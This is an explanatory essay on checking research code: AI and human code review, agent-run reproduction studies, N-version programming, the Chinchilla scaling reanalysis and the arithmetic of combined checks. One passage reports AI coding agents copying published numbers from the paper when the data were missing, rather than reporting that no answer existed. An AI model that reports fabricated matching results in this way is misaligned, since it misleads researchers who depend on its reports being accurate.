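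Evidence from research code is less encouraging. In the 2024 reproduction experiment, teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than teams without it, and people who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Both results come from models that are now far out of date, but the evidence on how people use AI reviews has changed more slowly than the models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a study of AI code reviewers, still cited the experiment by Tufano and colleagues as its controlled evidence on how people use these reviews.

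### Reproducing papers with an agent

An agent can save a lot of time when it does work the person would otherwise have to do. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five evaluators try to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, for a total of 50 attempts. Evaluators worked with an agent running GPT-5.4 in half of the attempts, and in the other half they could search the web but not use AI.

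Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 unassisted attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did everything except two set-up steps that the researchers had left to the person. The evaluators found the agent most useful for installing software and running code.

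However, the study measured speed, not error detection. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers beyond the published numbers, so they could not tell whether each attempt's result was correct. In one attempt the agent made major errors and the evaluator had to redirect it, but nobody knows how many errors the evaluators missed. The evaluators were also co-authors and knew when they had help, which could have affected how they worked.

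Faster reproduction may make some bugs harder to notice. Nadgir and colleagues point out that people who reproduce a result by hand learn about the code, the data and the paper. A person who has to open a data file to get a program running may see that the same city is spelled several ways. If an AI agent does this work and reports that the numbers match, the person has less reason to open the file.

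### Human approval in AI-run social science

People can also control an AI system's work by approving it at certain points. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a group of AI agents that take a social-science study from the question to the paper. A person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the paper. They gave the first two approvals before they could see the final results.

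The researchers switched this human approval on and off. They also varied whether fixed programs or code newly written by the AI prepared the data and calculated the results. Three experts who did not know which version they were judging looked for critical failures, such as a question that the data could not answer or a conclusion that did not match the results. Each figure is the failure rate in 20 runs:

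| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human approval and 21 of 40 failed without it. That difference is 1.85 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. In a separate comparison of 200 runs, using both safeguards cut the failure rate from 72% to 16%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. But that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human approval.

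The failure rate also depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted refusals. They recorded a success if the person refused to approve a flawed paper. If seven of 20 papers are flawed and the person refuses to approve three of them, the failure rate falls from 35% to 20%, although nobody has corrected a flaw. Stopping a false claim is useful, but a person who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero.

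In one run, the agents studied how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, a sign of poor health. Their method assumed that the groups they compared would have followed similar trends without the scheme, but a statistical check showed that the trends had differed before the scheme began. The AI reviewers played this down at first and treated it as a reason not to publish only after repeated rounds of review. The person then refused to approve the paper.

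This problem was in the design of the study. In the 200-run comparison, an unworkable question or a weak design was the main problem in 41 of the 88 failures. Most of the others had made-up references or facts, or conclusions that did not match the results. Only two failures came from errors in processing data or running code. The experts were judging the studies' feasibility, design and consistency, so they may not have noticed silent bugs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that human approval can stop badly designed studies than that it can catch bugs.

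### How researchers check code written by AI

In everyday research, few people check AI-written code as closely as the participants in these experiments did. In the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the most common check was running the code, and about half of the researchers (49.2%) described just one kind of check. Only 19.4% described reading the code, and 7.5% described comparing its output with a result they already had. That comparison is one of the more promising ways to expose a silent bug, because it lets the researcher judge the output by more than whether it looks plausible.

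Programmers described similar checks regardless of experience, but the less experienced had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while the experienced had more confidence in themselves. The most common task was preparing data, which is where bugs such as a bad merge or early scaling occur. Most of these researchers used chatbots, so their answers may not reflect how people check the work of today's agents.

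People seem to be reviewing AI research code less closely than before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. But comments would also become rarer if authors had already used an AI to fix the obvious problems.

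An AI's findings only help if people act on them. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments by human reviewers led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools, depending on the tool. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues accepted AI comments far more often, but they only had to keep a comment in the review, which takes no work, rather than change the code.

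### Who should review first

A reviewer can start from the AI's review, review alone before seeing it, or work separately from the AI and merge the two lists afterwards. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before they see the AI's comments, so that the comments can't narrow their search. But they tested only reviewers who started from the AI's review, so their study doesn't show whether reviewing alone first finds more faults.

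The evidence for letting the person go first comes from other tasks. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product reviews and an AI summary of them, in different orders. Whichever came first influenced people's opinions most. The reviews could change an opinion people had already formed, but the AI summaries could not. O'Brien and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think about the problem before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort.

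If the same holds for code, a person who reviews first will search more widely but may dismiss correct findings that the AI adds later. Reviewing first does not protect against mistakes that the person and the AI share. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave an AI's wrong estimates more weight when those estimates agreed with their own initial errors.

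AI can also help more when a person already suspects a problem. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), every model's first answer about a flawed proof in a 1985 economics paper was that the proof was correct. The models became useful after a person had identified a possible flaw, because they reduced the work needed to check it.

Working separately keeps the human and AI lists from influencing each other. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared separate human and AI reviews of 72 student statistics projects. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four versions of an AI reviewer, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the same reports and code. On average, each version raised only 32% to 36% of the issues in the human reviews.

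The AI reviewers missed many problems with interpretation, argument and presentation, but they found bugs in the code that the students had overlooked. One project compared a disease model with and without immigration. Its code added immigration to the settings but never rebuilt the model, so both versions almost certainly ran without immigration and the comparison was meaningless. Only the AI reviewer without special instructions caught this bug, and Lee and colleagues agreed after inspecting the code. The other three AI reviewers followed guidance on statistical methods, which may have drawn their attention away from the code.

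In another project, the code compared reported cases with the number of people currently infected instead of the number of new infections, which is the usual comparison. The students noticed that the model fitted the data badly, but they suspected its treatment of random variation. All four AI reviewers identified the mistake. Combining the students' reviews with the AI reviews would have connected the poor fit with its likely cause.

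Lee and colleagues compared the lists but did not test what happens when someone merges them. They also confirmed only some of the AI's findings, so a merged list could contain many false alarms. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, and about 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. Someone would have to separate those from the rest, on top of doing a full review.

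Using an AI to merge the lists could bring back the influence that working separately is meant to prevent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that when an AI judged several criticisms of the same paper in one conversation, its earlier judgments affected its later ones. The AI rated three similar concerns as significant with almost identical reasoning, while human experts considered them only marginally significant. Judging each criticism in a new conversation might prevent this, but the AI would have to reread the paper each time.

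## What running the experiment again adds to reading it

How much a reviewer learns from rerunning an experiment depends on what they change. Rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any bug along with the result. Reviewers can learn more by testing parts of the code on inputs with known answers, changing one choice at a time, or rewriting the code from the experiment's description.

### One leak and four checks

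Suppose researchers want to predict a disease from blood samples. They have 100 people, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements per person. Their code keeps the 20 measurements most strongly associated with the disease, then splits the people into training and test groups and fits a model. They report 95% accuracy. The code has data leakage, because it uses the test group's diagnoses to choose the measurements.

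If a reviewer reruns the code with the same random seed, they will get 95% again. Similarly, almost all the human-only teams in the 2024 reproduction experiment obtained the published results using code with known errors.

A test with a known answer reveals more. The reviewer shuffles the diagnoses among the 100 people and runs the whole program. Shuffling removes any real link between the measurements and the diagnoses, so a sound program should be right about 50% of the time. The faulty program still searches 5,000 measurements for the 20 that best match the shuffled diagnoses. By chance, those 20 will have correlations of about 0.32 with the diagnoses, in the test group as well as the training group. A model that simply combines them will be right roughly 90% of the time, far more than is plausible without a leak.

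The reviewer has to shuffle the diagnoses before the program selects the measurements, or the score will fall to about 50% and the leak will stay hidden. Shuffling can't expose early scaling, because scaling never uses the diagnoses. To check for that bug, the reviewer can change one number in the test data and confirm that the mean used for scaling stays the same.

Changing one choice at a time shows how much a bug matters. The reviewer moves the selection step to after the split and leaves everything else alone. The bug probably changed the conclusion if accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, but probably not if accuracy falls only to 94%. With so few people in the test group, the reviewer should repeat this over many random splits. But the reviewer would only try this if they already suspected the selection step.

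Someone who rewrites the experiment from scratch can expose a bug without suspecting one, but may also repeat it. If the paper says only that the researchers selected 20 measurements and tested the model on held-out people, a new programmer could select the measurements before or after splitting the data. If they select them before the split, both programs will give the same wrong answer. This is a real risk, since Moscovich and Rosset found a similar mistake even in papers in *Science*. If they select them after the split, the results will differ, but the difference alone won't show which program is wrong.

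### Nine programs for the same seismic data

Programs that should give the same answer can give very different ones. Oil companies process seismic data, which are recordings of waves reflected from layers of rock, to decide where to drill. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine software packages for this work. Commercial rivals had developed them separately, but much of the software implemented the same published mathematics. All nine packages received the same data, and a 46-page document specified the order of the steps and the settings.

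After the first step, which only converts the data to another format, the packages agreed to about six significant figures. The typical disagreement then grew to about 8% within a few steps, and to around 100% by the stage that geologists inspect. Only about one significant figure was still reliable, but geologists base some conclusions on two or three. Hatton warns that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

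Differences between computers explain little of this, because results from a single package run on different machines agreed to about four significant figures. Software faults are a better explanation. Some output was shifted by one or two time steps, which typically happens when a program starts counting in the wrong place. Hatton removed these shifts before measuring the disagreement. The researchers reported discrepancies to packages' developers several times, and each time the developers found a fault and correcting it made the discrepancy disappear.

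This kind of comparison suits research because nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But it reveals only faults that make the programs differ, so a mistake shared by all nine packages would have gone undetected.

### Whether independent programs fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how often separate programmers make the same mistakes. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, all working from the same specification. Once each program had passed the required 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

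The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, when writing code to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, some students checked whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute this omission to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

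AI-written programs also share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs, by different models and in different languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain them when they lie almost in a line.

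Using several programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote can overrule a mistake only when just one of the three programs makes it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five AI-written programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the expected gain. Varying the instructions to the model had little effect. The models were mostly small or old, so the exact figures may not hold today. But a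 reviewer who wants a second implementation has good reason to use a different model from the one that wrote the first.

### The Chinchilla estimates

Sometimes a reviewer can redo the decisive part of an experiment without repeating the expensive part. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

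$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* measures how badly a model predicts text, *N* is its number of parameters (the numbers it adjusts in training), and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text. The researchers estimated the other five values from the data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and computing budget, and its colour gave *L*. They then fitted the formula to 240 of these points. The published values implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new fit gave about 20. That agreed with the original study's two other methods and with the ratio the original team had used to train its model, Chinchilla.

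The published estimates were also suspiciously precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how model size should grow with the budget. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

The original authors later confirmed the cause. Their code averaged the errors of the fit over all the data points instead of adding them, so the fitting program stopped too early. In principle, averaging and adding lead to the same best fit, because an average is the total divided by a constant. But fitting programs usually stop when further improvements become very small, and dividing by several hundred makes every improvement look small. A reviewer reading the code could easily have thought the average was harmless.

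This bug changed the result of one method but not the paper's main conclusion that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Later tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supported that conclusion.

The reanalysis contained an error too. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) repeated the data extraction and found that Besiroglu and colleagues had misjudged the position of some labels on the chart, which made their model sizes wrong by about 10%. Correcting this changed the fit only slightly.

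A further reanalysis, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), also found that the range should be more than 40 times wider. It reproduced the narrow range with a different shortcut, in which every repeated fit starts from the solution to the first one. Two different mistakes can therefore produce the same wrong number, so the original authors' explanation is better evidence of what happened than a reanalysis that reproduces the number.

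Changing one choice at a time helped explain a larger disagreement, between Kaplan and colleagues and the later study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which gave very different advice on model size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and traced the gap to three differences: whether the calculation included the computation in the model's last layer, how slowly the learning rate rose at the start of training, and whether the researchers tuned the training settings for each model size. With these corrected, the result agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the gap came from how the learning rate falls during training, but this turned out not to be essential.

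### Agents that reproduce studies

AI agents can now do much of the work of rerunning a study. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them 221 questions, such as the size of an effect in a particular table. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) answered 93.4% correctly, and Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex) answered 62.1%. Claude Code got past every missing package and wrong file path without help.

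For nearly all the questions, an answer counted as correct if it matched the published result. The researchers had run the code three times and kept only results that matched the paper each time. The test therefore measures whether an agent can run a study's code, not whether it can find errors in it. An agent that noticed and fixed a bug could lose points because its answer would no longer match.

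Ten of the questions had no answer because the data were missing. Both agents recognized this every time when they had only the data and code. When they also had the paper, Claude Code was right 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the number from the paper. When the instructions also encouraged them to match the published findings, Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but a reviewer can easily prevent copying by withholding the published results until the agent has reported its own.

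*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new code from the paper, the data and a list of variables. The system runs the code, and a language model scores the output from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the published table or figure. If the score is below 95, the model lists the differences and revises the code, for up to 100 attempts.

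They tested the system on a 1996 study of musical tastes. Its best scores were 74, 63 and 85 for the three tables and 95 for the figure, so only the figure met the standard for success. The work cost about $55. Two students who did the same job by hand took about 45 hours and got results of similar quality. The system also made serious mistakes along the way. One early attempt treated most people's ethnicity as missing, which left only 37 people in an analysis and reversed two effects.

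The system does not have access to the original code, and Kubota and colleagues did not test it on studies with known errors, so its detection rate is unknown. It could also hide errors, because it revises its code to match the published numbers and may repeat the original bug. In the blood-sample example, a version with the leak would score higher than a correct one. Kubota and colleagues describe reproducibility as "a reliability check, not a validity proof", and recommend that people investigate when a mismatch persists.

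### The arithmetic of combined checks

Let *d* be the share of faults that one check catches, and *c* the share of the remaining faults that a second check catches. Together they miss

$$(1 - d)(1 - c)$$

If two checks each catch half of the faults independently, together they miss 25%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second check adds nothing.

Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and each check catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. Two checks together miss 4% of the easy faults (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% of the hard ones (0.8 × 0.8), or 34% of all faults. Adding more checks of the same kind helps slowly. Five checks miss 16% of all faults, compared with 3% if they were independent.

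A second check with different strengths helps much more than one with similar strengths. If it catches 20% of the faults that are easy for the first check and 80% of those that are hard for it, the two together miss 16% of faults (0.2 × 0.8), about the same share as five similar checks would miss.

| Two checks that each catch 50% of faults | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| They miss the same faults | 50% |
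| They find the same faults hard | 34% |
| They are independent | 25% |
| They have opposite strengths | 16% |

In the experiments with small programs, readers and testers did well on different types of fault, which is a reason to combine reading with running instead of reading twice. Similarly, in research code, a reader may overlook a leak whose parts are in two files, but shuffling the labels can expose it. Shuffling would not expose a program that counts right answers as wrong, because the score on shuffled labels would be about 50% with or without the bug, but a reader could spot the reversed line.

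Each extra check also adds false alarms, just as asking about many types of flaw in turn does.

### Choosing what to rerun

Retraining a large model can cost more than a reviewer can afford, so it makes sense to start with checks that need little computing. A reviewer can recalculate scores from saved answers, shuffle labels in a small sample, or refit a formula to recorded results. The Chinchilla reanalysis required no new training, whereas Porian and colleagues used more than 900 training runs.

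Rerunning the experiment with a smaller model also saves money, but it can miss bugs that appear at full scale. The DeepSpeed bug, for example, affected training only when the software split a batch into pieces. With a small model, the software might process each batch whole and never trigger the bug. The reviewer can avoid this problem by making the software split those batches too.

Let *p* be the chance that a result is wrong, *r* the chance that a rerun would reveal this, *L* the computing time that a wrong result would waste, and *C* the cost of the rerun. The rerun is worthwhile if

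$$p\,r\,L > C$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a result is wrong, a wrong result would waste 100,000 processor-hours, and a rerun takes 2,000. If a rerun with separately written training code would reveal half of all errors, it saves 2,500 hours on average, which is more than it takes. If rerunning the original code would reveal only 5% of errors, it saves 250 hours on average.

By this reasoning, reviewers should prioritize results that decide what researchers do next, and close comparisons, which a small bug can reverse. In a close comparison, they should check the baseline at least as carefully as the new method, because the researchers who ran the experiment have less reason to notice a baseline score that is too low. Reviewers should also check some negative results, since researchers rarely return to an idea they have dropped.

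A rerun can also differ from the original by chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across random seeds, two correct runs will differ by more than one point about 16% of the time. The reviewer should therefore try several seeds before treating a gap of that size as a sign of a bug.

Reviewers who rerun only surprising results will miss bugs that produce the expected answer, so they should also rerun some experiments chosen at random. If 10% of a research agent's experiments are faulty and rerunning a faulty one has a 50% chance of revealing the fault, 20 random reruns have a 64% chance of exposing at least one.
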